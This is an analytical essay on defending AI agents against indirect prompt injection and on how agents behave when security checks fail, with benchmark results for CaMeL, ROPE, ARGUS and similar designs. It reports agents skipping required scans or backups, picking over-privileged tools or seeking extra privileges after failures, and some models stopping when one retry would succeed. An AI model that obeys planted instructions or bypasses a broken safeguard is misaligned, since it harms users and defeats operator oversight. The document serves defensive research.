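An agent that answers email or books hotels has to read text written by strangers. If a hotel review contains an instruction to send the user's documents to a certain address, and the agent obeys it, that is a prompt injection. In *Agentic AI Security*, Chhabra, Datta and colleagues (2025) distinguish direct injection, in which the attacker gives the instruction to the model, from indirect injection, in which the attacker plants it in material that the model reads while working for someone else.

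Indirect injection is hard to prevent because a language model receives both the user's request and a stranger's review as text. Some defences scan the text for suspicious instructions. The three designs below instead limit what an agent can do after reading it. These limits can also stop the agent from doing legitimate work that depends on what other people write, such as bills, invitations and emails from colleagues.

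### How AgentDojo scores a defence

Much of the research uses a benchmark by Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*. It simulates an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank, and contains 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill saved in a file. Each task also runs with every attacker's goal written for the same setting, which makes 629 attack cases. A program checks the final state of the simulated accounts and inboxes, so the scoring doesn't depend on another model's judgement. There are three scores:

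- Task completion without attack is the share of the 97 tasks that the agent completes when nobody interferes.
- Task completion under attack is the share of the 629 cases in which the agent completes the user's task without harmful side effects.
- Attack success is the share of the 629 cases in which the agent does what the attacker wanted.

If a planted instruction distracts the agent from paying the bill but doesn't get the attacker any money, both the task and the attack count as failed.

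### Choosing the tools in advance

The tool filter is the simplest of the three designs. The model chooses the tools it needs for the user's request before it sees any outside text, and the harness removes the others. If the user wants a summary of the day's email, the agent keeps the tool for reading messages and loses the one for sending them, so a planted instruction to forward the inbox has no effect.

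In tests by Debenedetti and colleagues, the tool filter reduced attack success to 7.5% with GPT-4o. It worked well partly because many user tasks only required reading, while the attacks required sending or changing something. The filter could not help in 17% of the cases, because the tools needed for the user's task were also enough for the attack.

*LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) compared the filter with other defences, also using GPT-4o. The averages below weight the four settings equally.

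| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8% | 58.8% | 44.4% |
| Tool filter | 71.2% | 60.1% | 8.9% |
| Detector that stops the run if it suspects an injection | 36.6% | 18.5% | 6.8% |
| Markers around the user's request | 75.7% | 66.5% | 28.0% |
| Repeating the request after each tool call | 85.7% | 68.3% | 27.3% |
| AgentSandbox | 82.0% | 65.0% | 4.3% |

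The paper's text gives 58.84% as the attack success rate without a defence, but that figure is the average task completion rate under attack. AgentSandbox, which gives each task a temporary agent with only the data it needs, has the best balance in the table, though the researchers who ran the test also designed it.

The agent with the tool filter completed 12 fewer tasks than the undefended agent, but none of the losses were in the travel setting. Most travel requests are for a recommendation, and it is easy to predict which tools that will require.

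Other tasks are less predictable. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, wrote 60 tasks in which the agent has to change its plan because of something it finds along the way. In one, the user asks the agent to transfer a code repository to a colleague. With a tool filter, this can fail as follows:

1. The model keeps the tool for transferring repositories. Nothing in the request mentions email, so the filter removes the inbox.
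2. The agent requests the transfer, and the code-hosting service replies that it has emailed a one-time passcode to confirm it.
3. The agent can't open the inbox, so it can't complete the transfer.

The filter stops the agent from reading passcodes, so one security control prevents the agent from satisfying another. An agent that can read passcodes is more useful to an attacker, but the restriction leaves the agent no safe way to finish the transfer the user asked for. Adding the filter reduced the number of tasks completed, out of 60, from 32 to 5 for GPT-4o, from 37 to 1 for GPT-5.1, and from 43 to 0 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

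### CaMeL and the emailed instruction

CaMeL (2025) fixes the agent's whole plan in advance. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) explains that a language model turns the user's request into a program before the agent reads anything from outside. An interpreter then runs the program. Outside text can fill in a value, such as the amount of a bill, but it can't add a step to the program.

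For the bill, the program would read the file, extract the amount and the account number, and make the payment. If the file also contains an instruction to email someone, the program won't do it, because it has no line that sends email. A forged account number would still be dangerous, so CaMeL also tracks where each value came from and applies rules about where it may go. These rules can also block legitimate work. A rule that allows payments only to accounts the user has named would stop the forgery, but also payment of a genuine bill whose account number appears only in the file.

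A fixed plan causes a more basic problem when the user delegates the choice of action. In another task by Li and colleagues, the user asks the agent to follow the instructions in John's email about updating a repository.

1. The model writes a program from the user's request. It can include a line that opens John's email, but it can't include the later steps because it doesn't yet know what John wants.
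2. The interpreter opens the email, which might ask for a new file and an invitation to a colleague.
3. The program stores this text as a value. It has no line for uploading a file or sending an invitation, and the text can't add one.
4. The program ends with John's request undone.

This limitation is deliberate, because if John's email could add steps to the program, an attacker's email could too. It is also impractical to write a program that covers everything John might ask for. *Kaer* (2026), which proposes a more flexible design, points out that such a program becomes either too complex to analyse or so permissive that it exposes the agent to injection.

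CaMeL completed none of the 60 tasks with any of the 12 models that Li and colleagues tested. Its attack success rate was also 0%, but an agent that never finishes these tasks is useless for them even without an attack.

#### Checking the 77%

CaMeL's designers reported a much smaller drop on AgentDojo, from 84% of tasks completed without a defence to 77% with CaMeL. The 84% is plausible, since GPT-4o completed 80 of the 97 tasks (82%) in the undefended runs by Zhang and colleagues. The 77% looks less reliable, because *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL with five models on the 57 tasks in the banking, Slack and travel settings and found much larger drops.

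| Model | Completed, no defence | Completed with CaMeL | Net loss in banking | Net loss in Slack | Net loss in travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 38 | 15 | 2 | 10 | 11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36 | 16 | 1 | 12 | 7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 23 | 2 | 15 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 51 | 22 | 9 | 16 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 44 | 30 | 3 | 11 | 0 |

These tests left out the 40 workspace tasks, but that can't explain the whole difference. Even if CaMeL had completed all 40, it would have needed about 35 of the other 57 to reach 77%, and it completed at most 30 of them in these tests. The models probably matter, because most are small and cheap, and writing a correct program in advance is harder than choosing one step at a time. The two teams may also have set up CaMeL differently.

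The average also hides how unevenly the losses are spread. Slack accounts for 37% of the tasks but 62% of the losses. With GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, CaMeL caused no losses in the travel setting, so a travel company and an office team could use the same defence with the same model and reach opposite conclusions about it.

Ma and colleagues' classification of the tasks suggests a reason. In 13 of the 20 travel tasks, the request contains everything the agent needs to decide what to do. None of the 21 Slack requests does. In 18, the agent has to find a detail such as a name or an address, and in the other three it has to find out what the task is. Those three are too few to explain losses of 10 to 16, so CaMeL must also have failed on many tasks with a predictable plan. One plausible cause is that the model has to write code for processing messages and web pages before seeing what they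 look like.

### Newer defences and newer models

Better models have not reliably lost fewer tasks with CaMeL. GPT-4o-mini lost 23 tasks and the newer GPT-5.4-mini lost 14, but DeepSeek-v4-Flash, which completed the most tasks without a defence, lost the most with CaMeL. On tasks that require a change of plan, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did no better with CaMeL than older models. These studies don't cover the strongest models of late 2026, which may write better programs, but even those models can't include John's instructions in a program they write before anyone has read his email.

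Some newer defences prevent fewer tasks. The table below shows results for GPT-4o-mini, which is an old model but has been tested with all of these designs. Most of the results come from Ma and colleagues, whose attacks adapt to the defence. CaMeL's AgentDyn result comes from Li and colleagues.

| Defence | AgentDojo tasks completed, of 57 | AgentDyn tasks completed, of 60 | Attack success on AgentDojo |
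|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38 | 28 | 52.4% |
| Progent, which updates tool permissions during the task | 36 | 4 | 7.7% |
| DRIFT, which checks departures from an initial plan | 28 | 11 | 6.4% |
| ROPE, which requires sensitive values to come from the user | 34 | 26 | 4.4% |
| CaMeL | 15 | 0 | 0.0% |

With ROPE (2026), agents completed only 4 fewer tasks on AgentDojo and 2 fewer on AgentDyn than without a defence, though ROPE's protection was somewhat weaker than CaMeL's. This is progress, but the reduction varies between models. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, agents completed 15 AgentDyn tasks under ROPE, compared with 22 without a defence.

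Progent seems to barely reduce task completion on AgentDojo but to be nearly unusable on AgentDyn. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to AgentDyn's larger number of tools, about 33 per task instead of 20. Progent assigns some permissions wrongly, and over a long task these mistakes accumulate until it blocks almost every useful tool.

Researchers have proposed several ways to let a plan change safely. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) illustrates the need with a coding agent asked to run the tests and fix any that fail. Each repair can change which test fails next, so nobody can write the full plan in advance. *Kaer* starts with a minimal plan and revises it when a step fails, but the agent can report the failure only by choosing from a fixed list of conditions. This keeps an attacker's text away from the planner, though an obstacle that isn't on the list may be hard to solve.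 *ActGuard* (2026) predicts which tools are plausible for the next step only, and checks an unexpected choice instead of automatically blocking it.

Besides preventing some tasks, many defences require extra computation. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) reviews 41 works, of which 33 require extra computation. Most of the defences it reviews can't support tasks whose next step depends on what the agent reads. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applied CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. On 17 tasks, the models processed 64% more input text than without a defence and generated about 35 times as much output text.

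Newer models have become better at ignoring planted instructions without any added defence. The adaptive attacks by Ma and colleagues succeeded in 52.4% of cases against GPT-4o-mini, 8.7% against GPT-5.4-mini and 1.8% against Claude Haiku 4.5. CaMeL reduced Haiku's figure to 0.5%, but it also prevented 17 of the 40 tasks that Haiku could complete without it. CaMeL has fewer successful attacks to stop on a model that already resists most of them, though a determined attacker might do better than these automated attacks.

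### Separation of duties

Accountants have long had a rule that the person who proposes a payment should not also approve it. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, applies this rule to agents that run commands on a computer. The work has four parts:

- A planner drafts the action.
- A policy gate allows it, refuses it or asks a person.
- An executor runs it only if the gate's approval is valid and the file to be run has not changed since.
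- An auditor reviews the records on a schedule.

In Jing's tests, 98.3% of 117 harmful commands got through when the agent could act directly. The full system, which included a sandbox, reduced this to 7.7%, but it also refused 6 of 54 legitimate actions (11.1%). With so few legitimate actions tested, the true refusal rate could plausibly be from 5% to 22%.

Jing traces all six refusals to a mismatch between the gate and the sandbox, not to the gate itself. For example, an agent converting a large file may need to save an intermediate version in the computer's temporary folder. The gate approves the action because its allowlist includes that folder, but the sandbox permits changes only in the session's working folder, so the executor cannot save the file.

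Jing recommends giving the sandbox and the gate the same boundary. If an administrator adds the temporary folder to the sandbox, the conversion works, but harmful commands can write there too. If the administrator instead removes the folder from the gate's list, the task still fails, but the gate rejects the request before the agent tries to act. Removing the sandbox would be a poor solution, because 30.8% of the harmful commands got through without it.

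These attack figures are not comparable with AgentDojo's. Jing starts with a harmful command the agent has already produced, whereas AgentDojo tests whether planted text can make the agent produce one. The 98.3% therefore measures how often such commands succeed when nothing checks them.

The 11.1% may also be too low for an agent that works overnight. In Jing's main figures, an action that the gate sends for approval counts as executed, but in actual use the system blocks it if nobody answers.

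Simply instructing a model to seek approval for dangerous actions interfered less with work but gave almost no protection. In a separate sample, Claude Opus 5 held back 1 of 30 legitimate actions and allowed 53 of 59 attempts to evade the rules. GPT-6 Astra allowed all the legitimate actions and all the evasion attempts.

One of Jing's bugs shows why security tests need to include legitimate tasks as well as attacks. A programming error made the gate fail on two types of structured request, and the system refused the request whenever the gate failed. This looked like stricter security in the attack results, although that part of the system did not work at all.

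### Repeated runs and tasks older than the defence

Many of these comparisons run each task only once, so chance can strongly affect the results. Jing asked three models to judge the same 150 actions five times each, with the randomness setting at zero. All five answers agreed for only 48.7% to 71.3% of the actions, depending on the model. Without a defence, Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 18 of the 60 AgentDyn tasks in Li and colleagues' test and 22 in Ma and colleagues' test. Small differences in set-up may have contributed to this gap, which is twice as large as the loss that ROPE caused with GPT-4o-mini.

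Chance can also make a defence look helpful. The filter PromptGuard raised GPT-5.4-mini's AgentDojo score from 44 tasks to 48, although it only screens outside text. A score of 44 out of 57 (77%) has a 95% margin of error of about 11 percentage points. CaMeL's loss of at least 14 tasks with every model is too large and consistent to dismiss as chance. ROPE's loss of 4 could be chance, and Ma and colleagues do not present small differences as findings.

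Repeating the runs would not correct a bias in the choice of tasks. AgentDojo dates from 2024, before CaMeL, and only 6 of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan, so a defence that forbids changes can do well on it. Researchers already knew of the problem by August 2025, when *IPIGuard* described tasks in which later tool calls depend on earlier responses. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, reported that a simple filter between the agent and its tools reached the lowest possible attack success with high task completion. They ask in their subtitle whether such filters are enough or the field needs stronger benchmarks.

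AgentDyn has the opposite bias. Its designers knew about CaMeL, and every task requires something CaMeL forbids. They also told the agents to finish without asking the user for confirmation, so the user can't approve an extra step. Some of AgentDyn's designers had helped design DRIFT, and *AutoDojo*'s lead author also designed ROPE. The results could still be correct, but a test by people with no defence of their own would be more convincing.

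*Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* finds that stronger defences make models worse at handling harmless text that looks like instructions, and that the usual scores don't capture this. For example, a model that has learned to disregard commands in outside text might leave out some of the steps when a user asks it to translate a recipe. Both benchmarks may miss this kind of failure.

A company therefore needs to know how many of its own tasks require the agent to change its plan because of what it reads. CaMeL's designers report that it completed 77% of AgentDojo's 97 tasks, or about 75. If all 75 were among the 91 that don't require a change of plan, CaMeL completed 82% of those. At that rate, and if it completed none of the tasks that do require a change, it would complete about 66% of tasks at a company where a fifth are like John's email, and 41% where half are.

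## How agents respond when a security check breaks down

CaMeL makes agents less reliable by stopping them from doing some legitimate work. But when a security check breaks down, an agent may find a way to finish the work without it.

Suppose a user asks an agent to send a report to a partner company, and the agent's instructions require a scan for confidential data before any upload, but the scanner is down. The agent could try again, use another scanner, or tell the user that the report has to wait. It could also skip the scan and upload the report anyway. The partner would still get the report, so the user might never learn that it hadn't been scanned.

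In *The Detour Is the Danger*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how often agents drop a protection when a security check breaks down. They treat the fault as something an attacker might cause, for instance by using up a shared service's quota, but an ordinary outage could have the same effect.

### Seven models and a failing safeguard

The researchers gave seven language models 12 tasks, four each in file editing, uploading and database queries. Each task required a protection, such as copying a file before changing it, scanning a document before uploading it, or checking access rights before querying a database. Each model did every task three times with no added faults, three times with random faults, and three times with faults aimed at the service that provided the protection. Of the 756 runs, 747 ended normally. The researchers judged the runs by the changed files, received uploads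 and executed queries, not by what the agents reported.

| Condition | Runs | Protection missing | Protection dropped after a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added faults | 251 | 33.5% | – |
| Random faults | 247 | 37.2% | 9 (3.6%) |
| Targeted faults | 249 | 49.4% | 41 (16.5%) |

Agents skipped a required protection in a third of the runs when nothing failed. At that rate, about 83 runs in each of the two groups with faults would have lacked protection anyway. The actual numbers were about 92 and 123, which is about 9 and 40 more than expected. These differences almost exactly match the numbers of runs in which the researchers saw an agent drop the protection after a fault, so the faults probably caused them.

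The 16.5% figure understates how often agents that normally follow their instructions drop the protection after a fault. In about 82 of the targeted runs, the agent had apparently skipped the protection from the start, so a fault could not cause the agent to drop it. In the other 167, the agent dropped it after a fault about a quarter of the time. Faults did not occur equally often in the random and targeted runs, so the gap between the two doesn't show that agents handle random faults better.

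Targeted faults raised the share of unprotected runs above the fault-free level by 58 percentage points for Qwen Plus, 28 for GPT-4o mini and 22 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The other four models showed no clear increase, but not all of them were safe. DeepSeek Flash kept the protection in all 36 of its targeted runs. GPT-4.1 mini never dropped a protection after a fault, but it had skipped the protection from the start in 25 of its 36 runs and completed no tasks with the protection in place.

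### Completed and completed safely

Agents still finished the task in 39 of the 50 runs in which they dropped a protection after a fault. A test that checks only whether the file has the new setting or the upload arrived would count all 39 as successes. It would also fail an agent that stopped and reported that the scanner was down. Developers who choose or train models by such a score may therefore favour the ones that skip broken checks. Ma and colleagues avoid this by separately scoring completion, loss of protection, and completion with the protection in place.

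The same problem affects tests of other risks. *AgentS4D* (Zhou, Ke and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 combinations of harness and model on office tasks that contained planted malicious content. Agents did something unsafe in 4,461 of 6,560 runs, and they also completed the task in 97% of those unsafe runs.

Separate scores can reverse a ranking. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) uses 544 scenarios in which an agent has three ordinary tools and three with much broader powers. Any one of the six can do the job. For example, an agent can change an employee's manager through the personnel system, which validates and logs the change, or bypass those checks by writing directly to the employee database. The first call to each ordinary tool fails with a temporary error, but a second call works.

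Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, ran these scenarios on eight models. The table shows five of the models. The last column gives the results when the agent's instructions also told it to prefer the tool with the fewest permissions and to retry at that level after a failure.

| Model | Completed | Completed without a powerful tool | Same, with the added instruction |
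|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 99.4% | 11.8% | 24.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 96.0% | 18.8% | 39.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 92.8% | 5.5% | 19.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.9% | 50.9% | 68.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.9% | 11.9% | 30.0% |

Qwen3-30B-A3B has a nearly perfect completion rate and Claude Sonnet 4.6 has a very low one, but they are level when only safe completions count. Claude usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors, often adding that it had deliberately avoided the powerful tools. This is safe but not very useful, since one more attempt with any ordinary tool would have completed the task. The added instruction made Claude both safer and more likely to finish, probably because it recommended retrying.

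In two models tested by Parkinson and colleagues, failures caused most of the risky choices. Qwen3-8B used a powerful tool in 8.1% of scenarios without failures and 70.4% with them. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the share rose from 6.1% to 87.7%. A third small model, Llama-3.1-8B, showed no change. Repeated failures also had an effect in tests by Yang and colleagues, where GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in 5 scenarios, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after trying two in 35.

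### How a failure becomes an unprotected action

Developers usually decide in advance whether a control fails open or closed, as GitLab did when it let Duo flows continue without a sandbox. In the upload example, nobody has made that decision for the system as a whole. The scanner itself fails closed, because it approves nothing when it is down. But the upload tool doesn't have to wait for a scan, so the system fails open if the model goes ahead with the upload.

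A second experiment by Ma and colleagues, with four models and 1,296 runs, supports this account. Agents dropped a protection after a fault in 314 runs and completed the task in 284 of them. In every case, the model had received the error and produced a new response before taking the unprotected action, so it was not carrying out a batch of calls it had already planned.

Clearer error messages did not help much. Agents dropped the protection in 43 of 143 runs when the protective service reported that it had failed. They did so in 44 of 143 runs when it reported incomplete work and in 48 of 142 when it reported an unknown outcome. In some runs, agents could also check a signed statement of whether the protection was in place. With that option, the number of runs in which DeepSeek Flash dropped the protection after an unknown outcome fell from 6 of 36 to none, but GPT-4o mini did not improve.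 In 68 runs, agents confirmed that the protection was missing and went ahead with the unprotected action anyway.

When the service reported incomplete work up to three times, Qwen Plus dropped the protection in all 11 runs in which it encountered the fault. The average over all 36 runs hides this consistency, because the model didn't encounter the fault in the other 25. In four of the 11 runs it took the sensitive action immediately, and in the other seven it first inspected something or made preparations.

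An unreliable check can weaken security as well as availability. Suppose a company's agents upload 10,000 files a month, and when the scanner fails, they upload the file anyway a quarter of the time. If the scanner fails on one call in 1,000, two or three files a month go out unscanned. If overload raises the failure rate to one call in 20, the number rises to about 125. Giving the scanner more capacity would then protect more data without changing the security rules.

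#### Why trying again is not always the answer

Many of these faults were temporary, so waiting would have restored the protection. DeepSeek V4 Pro dropped the protection in 7 of 36 runs even when the service failed only once, and in 20 of 36 when the service failed up to three times.

Models often don't retry a failed call unless told to. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) found in *Same Error, Different Recovery* that five of six mid-sized open models repeated a call after a temporary error in at most 37% of cases. They then put the error in a new message after the failed call, with an instruction to retry, correct the call or stop. On a benchmark of tool failures, this raised success on visible errors by 14.2 percentage points for small models and 10.5 for larger ones.

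An agent can usually repeat a scan without harm, but repeating a payment may charge someone twice. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested cases where an action succeeded but its confirmation was lost, as can happen when an agent refreshes a login. Simple retries duplicated the action in 53.3% of trials. Attaching a unique key to each action, so that a service could recognize a repeat, reduced this only to 45.4%, because just three of the 12 services supported such keys. The tests used two small models, but any model that retried would face the same problem with services that don't support keys.

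A good response depends on the fault. *Bench2Robust* (2026) divides failures into those a retry can fix, those that require another tool, and those with no remaining solution. When a required scan has no substitute, the agent should stop, even though stopping counts as a failure in a completion score.

### How ARGUS keeps the requirement in force

CaMeL's fixed plan would make it hard for an agent to skip a scan, but also hard to switch to another scanner. ARGUS, which Ma and colleagues propose, lets the agent change its plan as long as the new plan meets the same security requirements. It works in three steps.

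1. **Keep the requirement apart from the plan.** The operator writes down the conditions for each sensitive action. An upload, for example, needs a successful scan and a valid authorization, but the rule doesn't specify which scanner. ARGUS records which conditions are met and links the evidence to the exact contents of the file and its destination. If the scanner fails, the authorization still counts and the scan remains outstanding. If the agent edits the file after a scan, it needs a new scan.
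2. **Check alternative plans.** The agent can submit a new series of steps, which ARGUS tries out in isolation, using copies of the files. Copying a file and then editing it passes. Editing it and then copying it fails, because the copy no longer preserves the original, although both plans leave a file that looks like a backup. The agent can use an approved plan only once, and only if the relevant files and permissions haven't changed.
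3. **Verify the requirement at the moment of action.** ARGUS checks the conditions again just before every upload, edit or query, whether or not the action belongs to an approved plan. If a condition isn't met, ARGUS refuses the action and reports what is missing.

The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) found that all but one of the enforcement systems it covered respond to a violation by blocking the action, logging it and continuing, or abandoning the task. The exception can replace a single forbidden call. None can plan a new series of steps that follows the rules and still reaches the goal. ARGUS leaves that planning to the agent, but gives it feedback and a safe place to test a plan.

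### Blocking with and without help

The researchers tested ARGUS in 864 runs with four models. In half of the runs, a protective service failed the first three times the agent called it. A third of all runs had no enforcement. Another third had a gate that blocked unprotected actions with a generic message. In the rest, the gate's message also described what was missing and how the agent could recover. The agents had the same tools for a legitimate recovery in all three versions.

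All 97 violations occurred without enforcement, and none occurred in the 576 runs scheduled with it. As Ma and colleagues acknowledge, a gate that refuses every unprotected action should produce zero violations if it works, so the completion figures are more informative than the violation count.

DeepSeek V4 Pro hardly needed the extra help. With a failing service and no enforcement, it completed all 36 tasks, but only 19 of them with the protection in place. With blocking alone, it completed nearly all the tasks, always with the protection in place. It could already find a safe route, and did so consistently once the unsafe one was blocked. In this case, a stricter control improved security while barely reducing the number of tasks completed.

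Blocking alone reduced task completion more for the weaker models. GPT-4o mini completed 9 of 35 tasks (25.7%) with the generic message and 21 of 33 (63.6%) with help. DeepSeek Flash went from 28 of 36 (77.8%) to 35 of 35. Qwen Plus gained less from the help. It completed 30 of 36 tasks without enforcement but only 7 with the protection in place. DeepSeek Flash's improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. GPT-4o mini's is larger but less certain, because its results varied more between tasks.

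The plan checker seems to have contributed little to these gains. ARGUS approved only 23 plans in the whole experiment, and the agents carried out 21 of them. Most of the benefit must have come from the gate and its clearer feedback, which fits Cursor's experience that agents recover better when an error names the restriction. A company could probably get much of the benefit without the plan checker.

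### What ARGUS depends on

ARGUS checks only the actions that pass through it. If an agent also has a general command line that can send files, it can upload a report without being checked. Someone also has to write the requirements beforehand. If nobody required a scan for a certain kind of upload, ARGUS lets that upload through unscanned, and if a rule is too strict, ARGUS blocks legitimate work.

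The researchers' payment example shows how this could happen. When a fee changed from 20 to 21, ARGUS cancelled the earlier approval even though the new fee was within the permitted limit. This precaution is sensible when money is involved, but a harmless change can then hold up a payment.

The kind of failure ARGUS is meant to handle can also affect ARGUS itself. Its evaluation used 448 scripted cases to test what happens when someone's authorization changes after a plan has been approved. The original version allowed all 112 actions that relied on outdated authority. An extended version, which checks the current authorization before each action, refused all 112. In 16 of those cases, the authorization had not been withdrawn, but the service that confirms it was down. The extended version therefore fails closed, refusing actions when it can't confirm authorization.

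All these tests used simulated services on a local machine, and the steps in the 448 cases followed a script instead of an agent's own decisions. Real services can fail in messier ways, such as slowing down, breaking for only some customers, or returning a wrong answer that looks normal.

Wrong answers are especially hard for agents to notice. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma et al., 2026) tested agents on tasks in which one tool returned either an error or a plausible but wrong result. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of the tasks when no tool failed, 49% when a tool gave a temporary error, and about 6% when it gave a temporary wrong result. A general warning that tools might fail raised the last two figures to 75.5% and 27.75%. A broken scanner that declares every file clean would be a fault of the second kind. ARGUS would presumably accept the scanner's result, because it relies on the scanner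 for its evidence.

The models in the ARGUS tests are also weaker than the best ones available in late 2026, which may respond better to a failed check. But greater ability alone has not solved the problem. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) describes GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 trying to get around obstacles on long computer tasks by seeking more privileges instead of stopping to ask the user. Chen and colleagues tested models on a coding task blocked by a fault that only outside help could fix. Gemini 3.5 Flash tried something improper in 18.0% of runs, compared with 4.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 4.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Changing models may therefore change how a company's system behaves when a check fails, even if the checks stay the same.

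## Weighing a control's failures against the harm it prevents

An agent that uploads a file while the scanner is down gives up some security to finish the task, usually without anyone's approval. The company that runs the agent can make this choice in advance by estimating how much harm a control prevents and how much its failures cause. Both estimates are expected losses, which are averages that weight each possible loss by its probability.

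### What to count

Compared with having no control, the net benefit of a control over a year is

N = a × s × L − (F × c + T × d + U + R)

The first product, a × s × L, is the harm prevented:

- a is the number of harmful actions attempted, whether an attacker or the agent's own mistake is behind them.
- s is the share of these that the control stops and nothing else would have stopped.
- L is the average loss when one succeeds.

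The terms in brackets are what the control costs:

- F is the number of legitimate actions the control blocks, and c is the average cost of each block.
- T is the number of hours of outage the control causes, and d is the cost of an hour.
- U is upkeep. Microsoft lists log storage, more expensive service tiers, staff training and outside testers, and notes that security findings can also delay planned work.
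- R is the harm added when users switch the control off. If they switch off only this control, they are no worse off than without it, and R is zero. It is higher if other protections go too, as with Docker's privileged mode.

Google's *Embracing Risk* describes a simple way to estimate the cost of an outage. If a service earns $1 million and every request is worth the same, raising its availability from 99.9% to 99.99% brings in another $900, so the improvement is worth making only if it costs less than $900. By the same reasoning, a security check that lowers availability by 0.09 percentage points costs this service $900. An agent fleet may lose more, because an outage can also destroy unfinished work.

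### A fleet that takes a million actions a day

Suppose a company's agents take one million legitimate actions a day and a control wrongly blocks 0.4% of them, the rate Anthropic measured for Claude Code's classifier. That is 4,000 blocks a day. If an agent can recover from each block with a 30-second retry, the company loses about 33 agent-hours a day. If each block ends a session and wastes 20 minutes of work, the company loses about 1,333 agent-hours a day.

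The table turns this into yearly costs. All the figures except the 0.4% are invented. An agent-hour costs $5. Without the control, there would be 50 harmful actions a year, each costing $20,000. The control stops 80% of them, but it also causes nine hours of outage at $10,000 an hour.

| Yearly amount | Each block costs 30 seconds | Each block ends a 20-minute session |
|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented | $800,000 | $800,000 |
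| False positives | −$61,000 | −$2,433,000 |
| Outages | −$90,000 | −$90,000 |
| Upkeep | −$150,000 | −$150,000 |
| Harm added when users switch it off | −$40,000 | −$40,000 |
| Net benefit | $459,000 | −$1,913,000 |

With the same error rate, the control is clearly worth having in one case and a large waste in the other. The second column probably overstates the control's value, since more users would switch off a control that kept ending their sessions.

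The control breaks even when the average block costs about 36 cents, which is a little over four minutes of agent time. If each block either uses 30 seconds of agent time or ends the session, the control stops being worthwhile when about one block in five ends the session. At $60 an hour, one minute of a person's time on each block would cost $1, well over the break-even amount.

The company would have to cut the false positive rate from 0.4% to 0.01% to make up for session-ending blocks through accuracy alone. Letting the agent continue after a refusal, as Claude Code does, may help as much without letting through additional harmful actions.

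### An error budget for a security control

A company also has to notice when a control starts to cause more failures than planned. Site reliability engineering, Google's approach to running large services, does this with an error budget, which is the amount of failure a team accepts over a set period. It equals 100% minus the reliability target. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) describes an online game with a target of 99.9%. If the game receives a million requests in four weeks, up to 1,000 of them may fail. If more than that fail, the team stops releasing changes, apart from top-priority repairs and security fixes, until the service is back within its target. A single incident that uses more than 20% of the budget requires a written review.

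Google introduced these budgets to settle a recurring argument between developers and reliability engineers. Developers want to release features quickly, while reliability engineers want fewer changes because changes cause roughly 70% of outages, according to Thurgood. A similar argument can arise between a security team that wants stricter rules and the people whose agents those rules stop.

Google's *Example SLO Document* gives each objective its own error budget, and a company could set a similar budget for a security control's wrongful blocks. The fleet above takes 28 million actions in four weeks, and the control wrongly blocks 112,000 of them. A budget of 0.5% would allow 140,000. A budget in agent-hours is better, because counting blocks treats a short retry the same as a lost session. If the four-week budget were 1,000 agent-hours and each block caused a 30-second retry, the retries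 would use 933 of those hours. If each block lost a 20-minute session instead, the budget would run out after 18 hours.

Measuring this is harder than measuring downtime, because a control that blocks a legitimate action records it as a success. Someone, preferably from outside the team that runs the control, has to review a random sample of refusals and decide which were wrong. Correct refusals and blocked security tests shouldn't count against the budget. Thurgood makes a similar allowance for errors caused by penetration testers.

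The game's policy exempts security fixes from the freeze, which would work badly here because nearly every change to a security control can be called a security fix, including the rule that used up the budget. A narrower exemption could cover only changes that respond to an active attack or a serious known flaw. The control should stay on during the freeze, but the team shouldn't add other restrictions until it has repaired the ones that block legitimate work. The company also needs to set a minimum share of harmful actions that the control must stop, because otherwise the easiest way to stay within the budget is to make the filter more lenient.

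### Testing a rule before enforcing it

A control in observe-only mode records what it would have blocked but lets everything through. *Design for a Changing Landscape* (Kaczorowski, Lunney and colleagues) recommends such a dry run where possible, because it reveals which users and systems a rule covers by mistake and which will have particular trouble complying.

A log of the actions a control would have refused doesn't show whether the agent would have recovered in 30 seconds or lost the session. That difference can determine whether the control is worth having, so the team also needs to enforce the rule on some test tasks.

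Observing also costs money, because the control prevents nothing in the meantime. The control in the example stops 40 harmful actions a year, so two weeks of observation would let through one or two, at an average total cost of about $31,000. If the wrongful blocks would have ended sessions, they would have cost $6,667 a day, and removing them would recover the $31,000 in under five days. If each would have caused a 30-second delay instead, recovering it would take six months, even with all of them removed.

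The next step, often called a canary release, is to enforce the rule on a small share of traffic. With 1% of the fleet, the team would see about 40 wrongful blocks a day. If a new version raises the false positive rate from 0.4% to 0.5%, the daily number rises to about 50, an increase that could easily be chance. After a week the expected totals are 280 and 350, and that difference is unlikely to be chance unless the blocks come in large groups. A rule that crashes every agent it reaches would show up within minutes, so even a very short trial is useful.

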